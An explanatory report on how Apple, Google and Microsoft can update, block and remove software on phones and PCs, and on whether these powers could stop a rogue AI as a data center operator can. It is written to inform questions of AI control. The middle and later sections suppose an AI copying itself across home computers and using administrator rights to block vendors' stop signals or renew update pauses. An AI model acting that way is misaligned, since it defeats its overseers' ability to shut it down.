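# How Apple, Google and Microsoft can update, block and remove software on consumer devices, and whether this compares with control of data centers

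## Why a device obeys its vendor

Apple, Google and Microsoft write the operating systems on most of the world's phones and personal computers. After a device is sold, the operating system's vendor can still send it new software, and can often block or remove software that the owner has installed. This control depends more on cryptography than on contracts, because the device contains cryptographic checks that only approved software can pass. An iPhone's owner has almost no way around these checks, while the owner of a Windows PC can switch many of them off.

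### From the signing key to the phone

An iPhone with automatic updates turned on can install new software overnight, while it charges and its owner sleeps. It may download the update over a hotel's wireless network, and anyone who controls that network could replace the file with another. A digital signature lets the phone tell Apple's software from a forgery without relying on the network.

Apple keeps a signing key secret and stores a matching public key in every iPhone. Both keys are very large numbers. To sign an update, Apple's computers reduce it to a short fingerprint, a number that comes out quite different if a single character of the software changes, and combine that fingerprint with the signing key to produce a signature. The phone computes the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature fits. Anyone with the public key can check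 a signature, but nobody knows a practical way to use it to make one or to work out the signing key. A signature that fits shows that the file came from a holder of Apple's signing key and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't show that the software is good.

Apple adds a step that lets it approve or refuse each installation. As Apple's *Secure software updates* explains, the phone sends an Apple server the fingerprints of the parts it is about to install, a random number for one-time use, and its chip's identification number. The server checks the fingerprints against a list of versions that Apple currently permits. If they match, it adds the chip's number and signs the result. This signed permission works only for that version on that phone, and the random number keeps an attacker from recording the server's reply and reusing it. Once Apple takes an old version off the list,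 owners can no longer install it, even if they have kept a copy.

An iPhone therefore needs a connection to Apple to update. When it starts, it checks the signed permission locally, so a phone that never goes online again can still start and will keep running the version it has.

### Certificates

A single pair of keys would be enough if Apple wrote all the software on the phone, but other companies write most of the apps. The phone therefore needs a way to recognize their keys too, which are numerous and increase every day. It does this with certificates, which are statements signed by Apple that a certain public key belongs to a certain developer or company. The phone needs to hold only Apple's public key from the start. It uses that key to check a developer's certificate, then uses the developer's key in the certificate to check the app.

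Every program on an iPhone must carry a signature that leads back to a certificate issued by Apple. Apple verifies the real-world identity of a person or business before issuing them a certificate, according to its *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. Apple can therefore link each app to a named developer, and by revoking that developer's certificate it can make devices reject what the developer signed.

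Under its default settings, a Mac requires two separate approvals to run software from outside Apple's store. Apple's *App code signing process in macOS* distinguishes the developer's signature, which shows that nobody has changed the program since the developer built it, from notarization, which shows that Apple has scanned a copy and found no known malware. A harmful program that no scanner yet recognizes can still pass notarization.

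Android has long accepted apps that developers sign with keys they generate themselves, without a certificate from Google. Google has begun to change this by tying apps to verified developer identities.

### The chain of checks at startup

The program that checks signatures is itself software, and an attacker who could replace it could skip the check. Designers deal with this by putting the first check where nobody can rewrite it. In an iPhone that place is the Boot ROM, a piece of memory whose content Apple fixes when the chip is made. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* traces the sequence from there:

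1. The processor runs the code in the Boot ROM, which contains Apple's root public key.
2. That code checks Apple's signature on iBoot, the program that loads the operating system.
3. iBoot checks and starts the kernel, the core of the operating system.
4. The kernel decides which apps may run, and demands a valid signature from each.

If the check on iBoot fails, the phone stops, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings. According to MIT's *Case study*, a teaching text on iPhone security, Apple can replace any link in the boot chain after the first, but a loader from another source fails the check. Owners who wanted to alter the system have had to look for flaws in it, a practice called jailbreaking.

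Android phones have a similar chain, which the Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* describes as running from a hardware-protected starting point up to the system software. But according to the project's *Device state*, only the device manufacturer knows the private key that signs its copy of Android. Samsung signs the copy on its phones, for example, and Google signs the one on its Pixels. Although Google leads Android's development, it therefore cannot replace the whole operating system on most Android phones by itself. It reaches them through the apps and services it adds on top.

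Some manufacturers also let the owner of an Android phone leave their control by unlocking the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. Unlocking it erases the data on the phone. The phone then shows a warning at startup and loads the installed operating system whether or not it is signed. A Pixel also accepts a key made by the owner and uses it to check the owner's own version of Android.

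Several companies share control of startup on Windows PCs through an industry standard called Secure Boot. Microsoft (2025) describes a hierarchy of keys in the firmware, the software built into the machine. The PC's manufacturer typically owns the top key. The keys below it may belong to Microsoft or the manufacturer, and anyone who holds one of them can change the lists of startup software that the machine accepts and rejects. Microsoft supplies the updates to the list of rejected software. Once the firmware has approved the Windows loader, Windows checks its own startup components and the kernel, as Microsoft's *Windows 8.1 Secure Boot Key Creation and Management Guidance* described for that earlier version. After startup, however, an ordinary Windows PC will usually run an unsigned program, perhaps after a warning.

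Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011 and expire between June 24 and October 19, 2026. Microsoft is automatically installing replacements on most personal PCs. A PC that misses them will still start and run normally and receive ordinary Windows updates, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). But it can no longer receive new protections for the startup phase, including additions to the list of rejected software, so its list will become increasingly outdated.

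### Owners and administrators

An administrator account on a computer lets a person install drivers, change system settings and overrule other users. The owner of an iPhone gets no such account, and none of the settings they can adjust lets unsigned code run.

On Windows, by contrast, administrators control the security of a device and can disable security features and uninstall security updates, according to Microsoft's criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to repair. Microsoft defends the boundary between ordinary programs and the kernel, but it does not treat the separation between administrators and the kernel as a security boundary. An administrator can therefore remove a protection that Microsoft has delivered to a PC. A program running with administrator rights can do much the same, whether or not a person told it to.

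The Mac is somewhere in between. A feature called System Integrity Protection restricts even the root account, the most powerful on the machine. Apple's *Learn how System Integrity Protection protects Mac* states that only processes with Apple's signature and a special permission may change the protected system files. The owner can turn this feature off. On a Mac with Apple's own processors, the owner can also choose a startup policy that allows a custom kernel, but must first restart the machine by holding down the power button. Apple's *Startup security in macOS* explains that malware cannot press the button, so only a human physically at the machine can make the change. Malware that has taken over an administrator's account can undo much of a Windows PC's protection by itself, but it cannot remove the deepest layer of protection on a recent Mac unless someone holds down the power button.

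An employer or school that manages its Macs centrally can put a password on recovery mode and forbid users to override the checks.

### The four powers

Vendors can intervene on a device in four ways, and each leaves something different behind.

The vendor's broadest power is to install software. A vendor that can add a component to the system can give itself a power it lacked before, since an update may carry a new list of blocked programs or a routine that deletes files. Help Net Security's *Google sets timeline for Android developer verification enforcement* (2026) reported, for example, that in June 2026 Google began to roll out a system service that installs itself on most Android devices. The service checks whether an app's developer has registered.

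A vendor can prevent software from being installed, or stop it from running once it is installed. An iPhone must receive Apple's confirmation before it first opens an app that a company has written for its own staff. On the Mac, Gatekeeper checks that a program is signed and notarized, and checks online whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. Users can open a program anyway or disable Gatekeeper completely, according to Apple's *Review Gatekeeper security technology and runtime protection*. Microsoft announced in *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (2026) that Windows would in future allow only properly signed apps, services and drivers by default, though users and administrators would still be able to override this.

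Google's new check happens earlier, at installation. It went live on September 30, 2026, for participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. From January 2027 Google will extend it to every country and then, over several months, to every source of apps, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). The check applies to certified Android devices, which Google has approved to ship with its Play store and services. Google says registered apps account for over 99% of Android installs, which suggests that most people will never notice the rule. Users can still install an unregistered app from a connected computer with a developer's tool, or through what Google's *Android developer verification* calls an "advanced flow" with extra security checkpoints.

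Vendors can also delete programs that are already on a device. The Mac's built-in antivirus, XProtect, blocks malware it recognizes, moves it to the Trash and alerts the user. It can also clean up an existing infection after Apple sends new information. By default, a Mac checks for these updates once a day, according to Apple's *Understand how XProtect works*. Google's Play Protect and Microsoft's Defender are the corresponding scanners on Android and Windows.

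Blocking an app from a store prevents new downloads there but doesn't affect copies people already have. How effective this is depends on whether people can get the app elsewhere. Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS* describes the App Store as the only source of apps for iPhones outside the European Union. Android has several competing stores, and PC users routinely download programs from the web.

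Microsoft no longer makes an operating system for phones. Google makes ChromeOS for laptops, and its startup checks are more like a phone's than like those of Windows. The vendors' powers on the four main kinds of device are as follows.

| Device and vendor | Install | Refuse to run | Delete | Close the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone (Apple) | Yes; Apple alone signs the system | Yes, for all apps | Possible through a system update | Yes; few other sources in most countries |
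| Certified Android phone (Google) | Google's own services; the whole system only on Pixel | Mainly at installation; owner can bypass the developer check | Yes, with Play Protect | Google Play only; other stores remain |
| Mac (Apple) | Yes; owner can loosen the startup policy | By default; owner can override | Yes, for malware that XProtect recognizes | Yes, but the web remains |
| Windows PC (Microsoft) | Yes; administrator can uninstall security updates | Startup software; limited for apps, and administrator can override | Yes, with Defender; administrator can interfere | Yes, but the web remains |

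### Why the question of AI arises

Vendors built these powers to counter malware, fraud and device theft, but people concerned with the control of AI see a further use for them. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers produced by training, which are stored in files that anyone can copy. Some developers publish their weights, and people run these open-weight models on home computers. A rogue AI, one that operates outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend, could conceivably spread copies of itself across computers belonging to thousands of people.

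In a data center, an operator can stop an AI system by cutting the power or network to machines in one place. No one has that control over dispersed hardware, the phones and computers in many owners' hands. The vendors come closest, because they already have a working channel to billions of these devices. To stop an AI system as reliably as a data center operator can, they would have to meet a higher standard than they usually do. Clearing a virus from 95% of infected machines counts as a success, but if an AI system can copy itself onward, the other 5% may be enough for it to return.

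## Delivering an update and making it compulsory

Installing new software is the vendors' broadest power and the one they use most. Apple, Google and Microsoft all send updates automatically, but they differ in how long an owner can delay an update and whether the owner can later reverse it. In 2025 Google used updates to cut the battery capacity of two Pixel phone models, and many owners did not want the change.

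### The steps of an update

To make an update, the vendor's engineers build source code into files that devices can install. The vendor then signs the files and usually offers them to a small share of devices first, though it could offer them to every device at once.

This staged release limits the damage from a mistake. Suppose an update stops one computer in a thousand from starting. A million computers fail if the vendor sends it to a billion at once, but only ten thousand fail if the vendor sends it to 1% of them first and halts when complaints come in. However, most devices have to wait for the update while the vendor watches the first ones.

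Microsoft also stops Windows Update from offering a new version of Windows to PCs with a known problem. Its *Windows 11, version 24H2 known issues and notifications* (2024) describes these "compatibility holds". In December 2024 Microsoft was withholding version 24H2 from two ASUS models, PCs with certain Chinese tax-filing programs and PCs with some of the Assassin's Creed games. After a fix for the problem program arrives, Windows Update may take another 48 hours to offer the new version. Microsoft has since begun to use machine learning to judge when a PC is ready for an upgrade, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft to force updates to Windows 11 25H2*.

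Devices usually download an update in the background, but most system updates take effect only after a restart. The operating system runs from a copy in memory, and changing the files in storage does not change that copy. A device with the repaired version in storage can therefore keep running the faulty version until it restarts.

Finally, the device reports to the vendor whether the installation worked, and the vendor uses these reports to decide how fast to widen the release. For example, PCs receive the replacement Secure Boot certificates only after they have sent enough signals of successful updates, according to Microsoft's notes for July 2026, reprinted in Windows Central's *Windows 11's latest update will let you pause updates indefinitely* (2026). A device that is switched off sends no report, so the vendor cannot tell whether the owner has refused the update or is just not using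 the device.

The main channels differ in who releases the update and what the owner can do about it. On devices that an employer or school manages, the administrator makes many of these choices.

| Channel | Who releases it | Can the owner delay or refuse? | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows monthly updates | Microsoft | Yes, for 35 days at a time, renewable without limit | Usually one a month |
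| Windows version upgrades | Microsoft | Yes, with the same pause; otherwise automatic | Yes |
| iPhone and Mac system updates | Apple | Yes, by turning automatic updates off | Yes |
| Apple's small security fixes | Apple | Yes, until a full update includes them | Usually, but a quicker one |
| Google Play services | Google | Hardly; they install automatically | No |
| Android system modules | Google, for most of them | Mainly by putting off the restart | Yes |
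| The whole Android system | The phone's manufacturer | Depends on the manufacturer | Yes |

### Windows

Microsoft releases security fixes for Windows every month and emergency fixes in between. In April 2026 it began combining the monthly fixes with updates to drivers, firmware and .NET, a library that many Windows programs use, so that most PCs would need only one restart a month. Microsoft's *Your Windows update experience just got updated* (2026) says that Windows downloads them in the background and installs them together. If an installation fails, Windows tries to repair it without involving the owner.

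For years, owners of Windows PCs could postpone updates but had no official way to refuse them. Windows 10 let them pause updates for up to 35 days, after which, Microsoft's support pages warned, they had to install the latest ones. Microsoft dropped this requirement in 2026, first for testers in April and then for the public in July. Tom's Hardware called it the first time since Windows 10 launched in 2015 that the company had officially let everyday users pause updates indefinitely.

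A single pause in Windows updates still lasts at most 35 days, but the owner can now extend it as often as they like. During a pause, Windows does not download or install any update that might need a restart and cancels those already in progress, according to Microsoft's *Pause updates in Windows*. The owner can also restart or shut down the PC without installing a waiting update.

An owner who wants to stay on an old version must therefore renew the pause every five weeks. If they forget, Windows installs the latest updates. This is probably how most people who paused updates for a holiday or an exam end up getting them. The time limit is a weaker safeguard against hostile software, because a program with administrator rights could presumably keep renewing the pause without the owner's knowledge.

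Microsoft also moves PCs from one version of Windows 11 to the next. It releases a new version in the second half of each year and supports it with monthly security fixes for 24 months on the Home and Pro editions. After that, Windows Update starts the upgrade automatically on consumer PCs and unmanaged business PCs, though the owner can choose when to restart, according to Microsoft's *End of servicing statement*.

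In practice, Microsoft starts moving PCs off a version of Windows 11 before support for it ends, as it did with version 24H2, whose support ended on October 13, 2026. Version 26H2 went from optional to automatic in about seven weeks. Microsoft released it on September 29, 2026, at first for people who had asked to get updates early. Huculak (2026) reports in *Microsoft expands automatic Windows 11 26H2 delivery through Windows Update* that Microsoft offered it more widely in late October and began installing it automatically on November 18 on unmanaged PCs with either of the two previous versions. One of those, 25H2, still had almost eleven months of support left, until October 12, 2027, according to a forum's copy of Microsoft's notices, *Known and Resolved issues for Windows 11 version 25H2*.

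An owner can still pause 26H2, as Mynavi News' *Microsoft、Windows 11 26H2の自動配信を開始 24H2・25H2搭載PCが対象* (2026) points out, so Huculak's conclusion that it is "no longer optional" for regular users is a little too strong. But pausing to avoid the new version also holds back the monthly security fixes, which leaves the device less protected.

The upgrade takes only minutes because most of 26H2 was already on these PCs. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft releases Windows 11 version 26H2* (2026), earlier monthly updates had delivered the new features, and the final package only activates them. Microsoft can therefore deliver the code for a new function over several months, then switch it on with a small download and one restart. If it ever needed a new function on many PCs quickly, having the code already installed would save much of the delivery time.

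### Apple

Apple makes both the iPhone and its operating system, so it does not have to wait for another manufacturer to release an update. But if the owner has turned off automatic updates, the phone stays on its current version until they choose to update it.

Between these full updates, Apple can send small repairs called Background Security Improvements. On March 17, 2026, it used one to fix a flaw in WebKit, the software Safari uses to display web pages. Apple offers these repairs only for the latest versions of the iPhone, iPad and Mac systems, according to its *About the security content of Background Security Improvements for iOS 26.3.1* (2026). An owner who puts off full updates therefore misses the small ones too.

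Owners can turn off the small repairs in the privacy and security settings. According to SecurityWeek, a device with this setting off receives a repair only when Apple includes it in a regular update. An owner who wants to avoid the repair permanently therefore has to refuse the regular updates as well.

Small repairs are also quicker to apply. An earlier form, which Apple called Rapid Security Responses, needed much less battery charge than a full update and took effect as soon as the device restarted. On a Mac, according to Apple's security guide, a repair to Safari took effect once the user had closed and reopened the browser. These fixes can change only certain parts of the system, so Apple would still need a full update to change the rest.

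### Android

Google can update some parts of Android directly, on phones from many manufacturers. One is Play services, a set of background programs that other apps rely on for functions such as location and notifications. In July 2025, for example, Google dealt with a bug that made Pixel phones slow to wake from standby. The fix apparently came through an automatic update to Play services rather than that month's system update, according to Heise's *Android 16*.

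Google also updates system modules, which are parts of Android that it can replace individually. A phone can keep receiving these updates after its manufacturer has stopped updating the whole system. The Pixel 4a, released in 2020, has had no version of Android newer than 13. In 2026, some of these phones began restarting repeatedly when Wi-Fi was on and location services were off. Brecher (2026) reports in *Google Pixel 4a boot loop bug finally fixed after 2 months* that a Google Play system update, the kind that delivers these modules, fixed the fault.

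That repair was slow and partly manual. Google dated the update July 1, but most Pixel 4a owners didn't get it until the end of the month. A phone that kept restarting could not install anything, so its owner first had to start it in safe mode and turn on location services.

The rest of the system, including the kernel and the drivers for the phone's hardware, comes from the manufacturer. Google can write and publish a kernel fix, but a manufacturer such as Samsung has to adapt it to its own phones, test it, and sign the result. A mobile carrier may then run its own tests before the update goes to phones on its network. Google cannot make these companies finish by a certain date. It controls the whole process only on its own Pixel phones, in the same way that Apple does on the iPhone.

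### Going back to an older version

An owner who dislikes an update may want to undo it. Vendors have a good reason to prevent this, because old versions contain flaws that attackers have had time to study. An old version still carries a genuine signature, so if a device checked only the signature, an attacker could install it and exploit a flaw that the vendor had already repaired.

iPhone owners cannot return to old versions of the software because Apple's server does not approve them. The small security repairs are an exception, since an owner can remove one and return to the full version it was added to, but no further. Apple may also withdraw a repair that causes problems.

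Windows gives PC owners more freedom. They can uninstall a version upgrade, and an administrator can uninstall security updates. In July 2026 Microsoft added point-in-time restore, which returns a PC's apps, settings and personal files to a recent state that Windows saved automatically. The feature is meant for repairing a PC after something goes wrong, but it might also bring back a program that an update had removed, at least until Windows Update removed it again.

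Google has used a cruder method on its Pixel phones: removing old software versions from its website. It did this in early 2025, when it wanted Pixel 4a owners to keep a new update. Removing the old versions makes it harder to go back, but an owner who has kept a copy may still be able to install it.

### The Pixel battery updates

On January 8, 2025, Google began sending an automatic update to every Pixel 4a. Google said that certain phones needed the update "to improve the stability of their battery's performance", and that the batteries in those phones would hold less charge. Google's *Pixel 4a Battery Performance Program* told owners that the phone would download the update when it was charged and online, then restart by itself to apply it.

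Google did not at first explain what was wrong with the batteries. The reason came out in March, when Australia's product safety regulator said in a recall notice that the update was meant to reduce the risk of overheating, which could cause fire or burns (9to5Google, *Pixel 4a battery update was due to overheating risk*, 2025).

By then, outsiders had worked out what the update did. Hector Martin, a programmer known for bringing Linux to Apple's newer Macs, found that it treated phones differently depending on who made their battery cells. Some Pixel 4a batteries contain cells from Lishen and others from Amperex Technology Limited. On phones with Lishen cells, the update lowered the battery's maximum charging voltage from 4.45 to 3.95 volts.

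The half-volt cut reduced the battery's usable voltage range by 43%. A Pixel 4a shuts down at about 3.3 volts, so the range fell from 4.45 − 3.3 = 1.15 volts to 3.95 − 3.3 = 0.65 volts. Charge does not rise in exact proportion to voltage, so Android Authority's *There is even more to the Google Pixel 4a's horrific battery update* (2025) also checked the phone's own table for converting voltage into a battery percentage. Before the update, 3.95 volts had corresponded to 56% of a full charge, so the update cut these phones' battery capacity by about 44%. It also halved their maximum charging speed.

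Google seems to have prepared the update in a hurry. It marked the update as an emergency release, which can skip some of the usual certification steps, and built the kernel on a developer's machine instead of its automated system. Android Authority took the haste and the removal of older versions as signs of a safety problem. The Australian notice confirmed one a month later.

Google offered the owners of affected phones a free battery replacement. According to Android Authority (2025), they could instead take $50 or a $100 discount on a new Pixel from Google's store. They had a year to decide. None of these options let an owner keep the old battery at its old capacity.

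Some owners avoided the battery limit for months by changing a setting in Android's hidden developer menu so that their phones would not install a downloaded update when they restarted. In July 2025, several of them wrote on Reddit that their phones had updated within the previous two days despite the setting. Android Authority's *Google just forced some Pixel 4a holdouts to finally install their battery-nerfing* (2025) could not establish how Google had done it. The evidence is a handful of user reports, which do not show how many such phones Google updated.

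That same month Google sent a similar update to the Pixel 6a, this time more openly. Google's *Pixel 6a Battery Performance Program* (2025) called the update "mandatory" and gave overheating as the reason. The recall notice from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) records incidents that caused serious burn injuries.

Google began sending the update to every Pixel 6a on July 8, 2025, but the limit applied only to phones that Google had identified as affected, and only once their batteries had completed 400 charge cycles. The phone warned its owner at 375 cycles. The limit then stayed on until someone replaced the battery, which restored normal capacity and charging speed. Owners could not turn the limit on early, even if they were worried about fire.

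Owners could again get a free battery. They could instead take $100 in cash, according to Back Market, or a discount code for Google's store. The offer excluded companies that had bought the phones in bulk, and free replacement was available only in some countries. Repair centers could charge for other damage, such as a cracked screen, or turn the phone away. Google closed the program on July 8, 2026. A phone that completes its 400th cycle after that date still loses capacity, but its owner can no longer claim a free battery.

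### What a vendor can do to the machine itself

Software governs much of what a device can do, so an update can change the phone someone bought. Google's Pixel updates took away nearly half the capacity of some batteries. Google could also pick out phones by a component that most owners had never heard of, and leave other phones of the same model alone.

Google could lower the voltage remotely because software already controlled it, but it could not repair a faulty battery cell that way. A phone had to be charged and online to receive the update. An owner could also avoid the update by unlocking the bootloader and installing a different operating system, though this erased the phone.

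Google also had unusual control because it made these phones as well as their software. The voltage limit is in the kernel, and only Samsung can replace the kernel on a Samsung phone. Google could ask Samsung for the same change, but could not make it through Play services. Apple could do something similar on an iPhone by itself. On a PC, the program that manages the battery often belongs to the manufacturer, so Microsoft might need help from Dell or Lenovo.

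The emergency gave Google a strong justification, since most owners would probably accept a weaker battery to avoid a fire, although many Pixel 4a owners evidently did not. Google has since begun using a milder form of the same control routinely. On the Pixel 6a and later phones, a feature called Battery Health Assistance lowers the battery's maximum voltage in stages between 200 and 1,000 charge cycles. Google says owners cannot turn it off on the Pixel 9a and later phones.

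## Withdrawing permission to run

Google limited the Pixel batteries by changing the phones' software. A vendor can usually stop a single program with a smaller step, by withdrawing the approval the program depends on. It can remove the app from its store, revoke the app's certificate, or add the app to a list that devices check before running software. All of these methods miss some copies, and most require the device to receive a message, which may never arrive.

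### Removal from a store

Apps already installed on phones normally keep working after Apple or Google removes them from its store. On August 13, 2020, for example, Epic Games added its own payment system to Fortnite, against the rules of both stores, and both companies removed the game the same day. People who already had it could keep playing. When Epic released a new season two weeks later, Android owners could download it from Epic's website, but iPhone owners could not get it because the App Store was their only source of updates.

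Removal therefore acts slowly on existing copies. If an app relies on its developer's servers, the old version tends to stop working when the developer eventually changes them. A program that needs no server can keep working, so someone who has downloaded an open-weight model and the software to run it can use both for as long as the device lasts.

### Revoking a developer's certificate

Revoking a certificate can stop copies that people have already installed. Apple did this to Facebook in January 2019.

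Apple lets companies give apps to their own employees without going through the App Store. A company signs these apps with an enterprise certificate, and Apple's rules forbid offering them to the public. On January 29, 2019, the news site TechCrunch reported that Facebook had broken this rule with an app called Facebook Research. Facebook paid users aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install the app, which let the company see much of what their phones sent and received. Apple revoked Facebook's enterprise certificate the next day.

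The revocation stopped the research app on iPhones, along with every other app Facebook had signed with the same certificate. Employees lost their test versions of Facebook and Instagram and their apps for checking shuttle buses and lunch menus. The public versions of Facebook and Instagram kept working because they came through the App Store and did not depend on that certificate. Apple restored Facebook's access on January 31. On the same day, it revoked Google's enterprise certificate over a similar research app and restored it within hours.

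A certificate identifies a developer, so Apple could not use it to block one of Facebook's apps without blocking the others signed with it. Revoking a developer's certificate also does not block copies of the same program signed by other developers, and anyone can build an open-source program and sign it with their own certificate.

Developers who distribute Mac programs outside Apple's store sign them with a Developer ID certificate. Programs signed before the certificate expires keep running afterward unless Apple revokes it.

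### Revoking a single program on the Mac

Apple can be more precise with notarized software. When it approves a program, it issues a ticket, which the developer usually attaches to the program so that a Mac can check it without a connection. If Apple later finds that the program is malicious, it can issue a revocation ticket, according to Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS*. Macs collect new revocation tickets in the background, much more often than they check for XProtect updates, and Gatekeeper then refuses to open the program. Apple can also issue revocation tickets for programs it never notarized.

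A revocation ticket matches the fingerprint of a particular file, so an attacker can evade it by changing the program slightly. When Apple discovers new malware, it may therefore revoke the developer's certificates, issue tickets for all the files it knows of, and write broader XProtect rules that can catch variants. Apple says these steps happen over seconds, hours and days. Gatekeeper acts when a program opens, so one that is already running would probably continue until it closes.

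### Microsoft's blocklists

Microsoft has less approval to withdraw, because Windows usually runs unsigned programs. It relies instead on lists of things that a PC should reject.

One list contains certificates that Windows must not trust. PCs normally fetch changes to it within a day, without restarting. Microsoft introduced this automatic delivery in June 2012, days after it withdrew trust from certificates that the spyware Flame had exploited to pass as Microsoft software. Distrusting a certificate works best against software that needs a valid signature, such as drivers, because a developer can remove the signature from an ordinary program and distribute it unsigned.

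Microsoft keeps a separate blocklist for drivers because they can run in the kernel, where a flaw is especially useful to an attacker. Someone with administrator rights can install an old driver that has a genuine signature and a known flaw, then use the flaw to take control of the kernel. Windows 11 has blocked many such drivers by default since its 2022 version. Microsoft leaves some flawed drivers off the list because blocking a driver can disable the hardware that needs it. An administrator can turn the list off.

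In 2022 Will Dormann, a security researcher, found that Windows 10 PCs had received no new entries to the driver list for about three years, although Microsoft had said that Windows Update would deliver them. During that time, the PCs continued to allow drivers that Microsoft considered dangerous, and their owners had no reason to suspect it. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and corrected it.

When Microsoft learns that attackers are exploiting a particular boot loader, it adds the loader to Secure Boot's list of forbidden startup programs and distributes the change through Windows Update. Windows Latest (2026) gives the example of BlackLotus, malware discovered in 2023 that could run before Windows started. BlackLotus exploited flaws in older Windows loaders, which fully updated Windows 11 PCs still ran because the loaders carried a trusted signature and were not yet on the list.

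Microsoft at first made revoking the old loaders optional, because recovery disks and backups containing the same loaders would no longer start a PC once its firmware rejected those loaders. A revoked loader fails only when the PC next starts, and the owner can still use it by turning off Secure Boot in the firmware settings.

### Stop signals and expiring permissions

Revoked certificates, revocation tickets and blocklists all depend on a message telling the device to stop running something, so the software keeps running if the message does not arrive. An expiring permission instead lapses on a set date unless the vendor renews it, so the software stops if no renewal arrives.

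*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that a remote off-switch is reliable only if permission to run expires. The paper is about licenses built into AI chips, but its reasoning applies to any machine in someone else's hands. The owner ultimately controls what information reaches the machine and can block a stop signal. If the machine needs a license that expires, the issuer can stop it by refusing to renew, and the owner gains nothing by cutting the connection.

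The argument matters most when someone wants to resist a stop signal. Most people with malware on their computers want it removed, so stop signals work well enough for everyday security. But malware with administrator rights can block a PC's access to the vendor's servers even if the owner wants it removed, and a capable AI system with the same rights could presumably do so too.

An expiring permission also works only if the device's owner can't remove the check or turn back the clock. Petrie and colleagues propose putting the chip and the processor that checks its license in a tamper-proof enclosure. On a Windows PC, an administrator can change the clock and interfere with much of the software that might check the permission.

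An iPhone is better suited to expiring permissions, and Apple already uses them for some apps from outside its store. When a company signs an app for its staff, the permission lasts at most a year. If someone signs an app with a free Apple account, it runs for seven days, and then they have to sign it again. Ordinary apps from the App Store have no such limit.

Expiry can be a slow way to stop an app. If Apple stopped renewing a seven-day permission at a random moment, the app would run for another three and a half days on average. With a one-year permission, the average would be six months. A stop signal can work much faster on a device that is online, so it makes sense to combine the two, as Apple does with enterprise apps. Facebook's employees lost their enterprise apps within a day or so after Apple revoked the permission, but a phone that stayed offline would presumably have kept running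 them until the permission expired.

A vendor could reduce the delay by issuing permissions that expire sooner, but devices would then have to contact it more often, and a fault in its servers would stop more software. Apple had a mild version of this problem on November 12, 2020, the day it released macOS Big Sur. The server that Macs used to check for revoked certificates became very slow, and programs took minutes to open or seemed to freeze on many Macs, including some not running Big Sur.

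Owners soon found that disconnecting from the internet solved the problem. Apple had designed the check so that a program would open if the Mac could not reach the server at all, but the Mac kept waiting if the server accepted the connection and then failed to respond. Disconnecting would also have let someone open a program that Apple had revoked, if their Mac had not yet received the revocation. If Apple had required fresh permission each time a program was opened, disconnecting would not have helped, and the programs would have stayed shut until Apple repaired its server.

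The mechanisms compare as follows.

| Mechanism | What it leaves untouched | Stop signal or expiring permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a store | Installed copies and other sources | Neither; the device normally receives no order to stop |
| Revocation of a Mac developer's certificate | Copies that another developer signed; Macs that cannot reach Apple | Stop signal |
| Revocation of an iPhone enterprise certificate | Apps from the App Store; offline phones for a time | Stop signal, with an expiring permission behind it |
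| Apple's revocation tickets | Altered copies; Macs that cannot reach Apple | Stop signal |
| Microsoft's distrusted certificates | Unsigned programs | Stop signal |
| Microsoft's driver blocklist | Flawed drivers not on the list; PCs with the list turned off | Stop signal |
| Secure Boot's forbidden list | PCs that have not restarted; PCs with Secure Boot turned off | Stop signal |
| Android developer verification | Apps already on the phone | Neither; Google's approval is needed once, at installation, and does not expire |

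### The Secure Boot certificates that expired in 2026

Maldonado (2026) reports in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that all four of Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates from 2011 had expired by October 24, 2026. PC firmware generally ignores the end date when it uses a certificate to check a loader, so expiry does not by itself withdraw the loader's permission to run.

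A PC without the replacement certificates therefore still starts, but its forbidden list gets no new entries. Microsoft authorized changes to the list with a key whose certificate expired on June 24, and a PC that has only this certificate cannot accept additions signed with the new key, according to Windows Latest. If attackers found another flaw like the one behind BlackLotus, Microsoft could repair the loader on most PCs but could not make a PC without the new certificates reject the old version.

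The PC also does not get future fixes to the Windows loader, including fixes for ways to bypass BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. Some components from other companies may also fail to update. Microsoft advises owners not to turn Secure Boot off to get around the expiry, since this would remove the protection they still have.

Some PCs need a firmware update from their manufacturer before they can take the new certificates, and manufacturers may no longer make these updates for older models. Versions of Windows that Microsoft has stopped supporting do not get the certificates unless the owner has joined its Extended Security Updates program, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). The PCs that miss the new certificates are therefore likely to be disproportionately old, and many of them already lack other protections.

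This is nearly the opposite of the off-switch that Petrie and colleagues describe. A PC that doesn't receive Microsoft's message keeps running, and Microsoft has less control over it than before.

Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026) relays Microsoft's warning that supported PCs may lose access to Windows Update unless they install certain security updates by May 17 or June 19, 2027. A PC that lost access would still work, but Microsoft could no longer use its main channel to send it repairs or new blocklists. An owner who kept renewing the 35-day pause on updates past the deadline might accidentally cut the PC off from Windows Update.

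### How Android developer verification works

Unlike the other mechanisms, Android developer verification requires approval in advance. When a user installs an app for the first time, the system service that Google added to most Android devices in 2026 checks whether a verified developer has registered the app's name together with the key that signed it.

Android Authority's *We finally know how Android's new app verification rules will actually work* (2025) explains that Google planned for phones to keep a record of popular apps so that people could install them offline. For a less common app, the phone has to contact Google unless the app store supplies a signed token that proves the app is registered. A person who is offline may be unable to install such an app in the usual way. The check resembles an expiring permission in that the lack of a response can block the software.

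The resemblance ends once the app is on the phone. Apps installed before the rule took effect continue to work, according to *Google's new Android sideloading rules are live* (Siddiqui, 2026). But if an app's developer has not registered, the phone's owner can update it only by using one of the exceptions to the rule.

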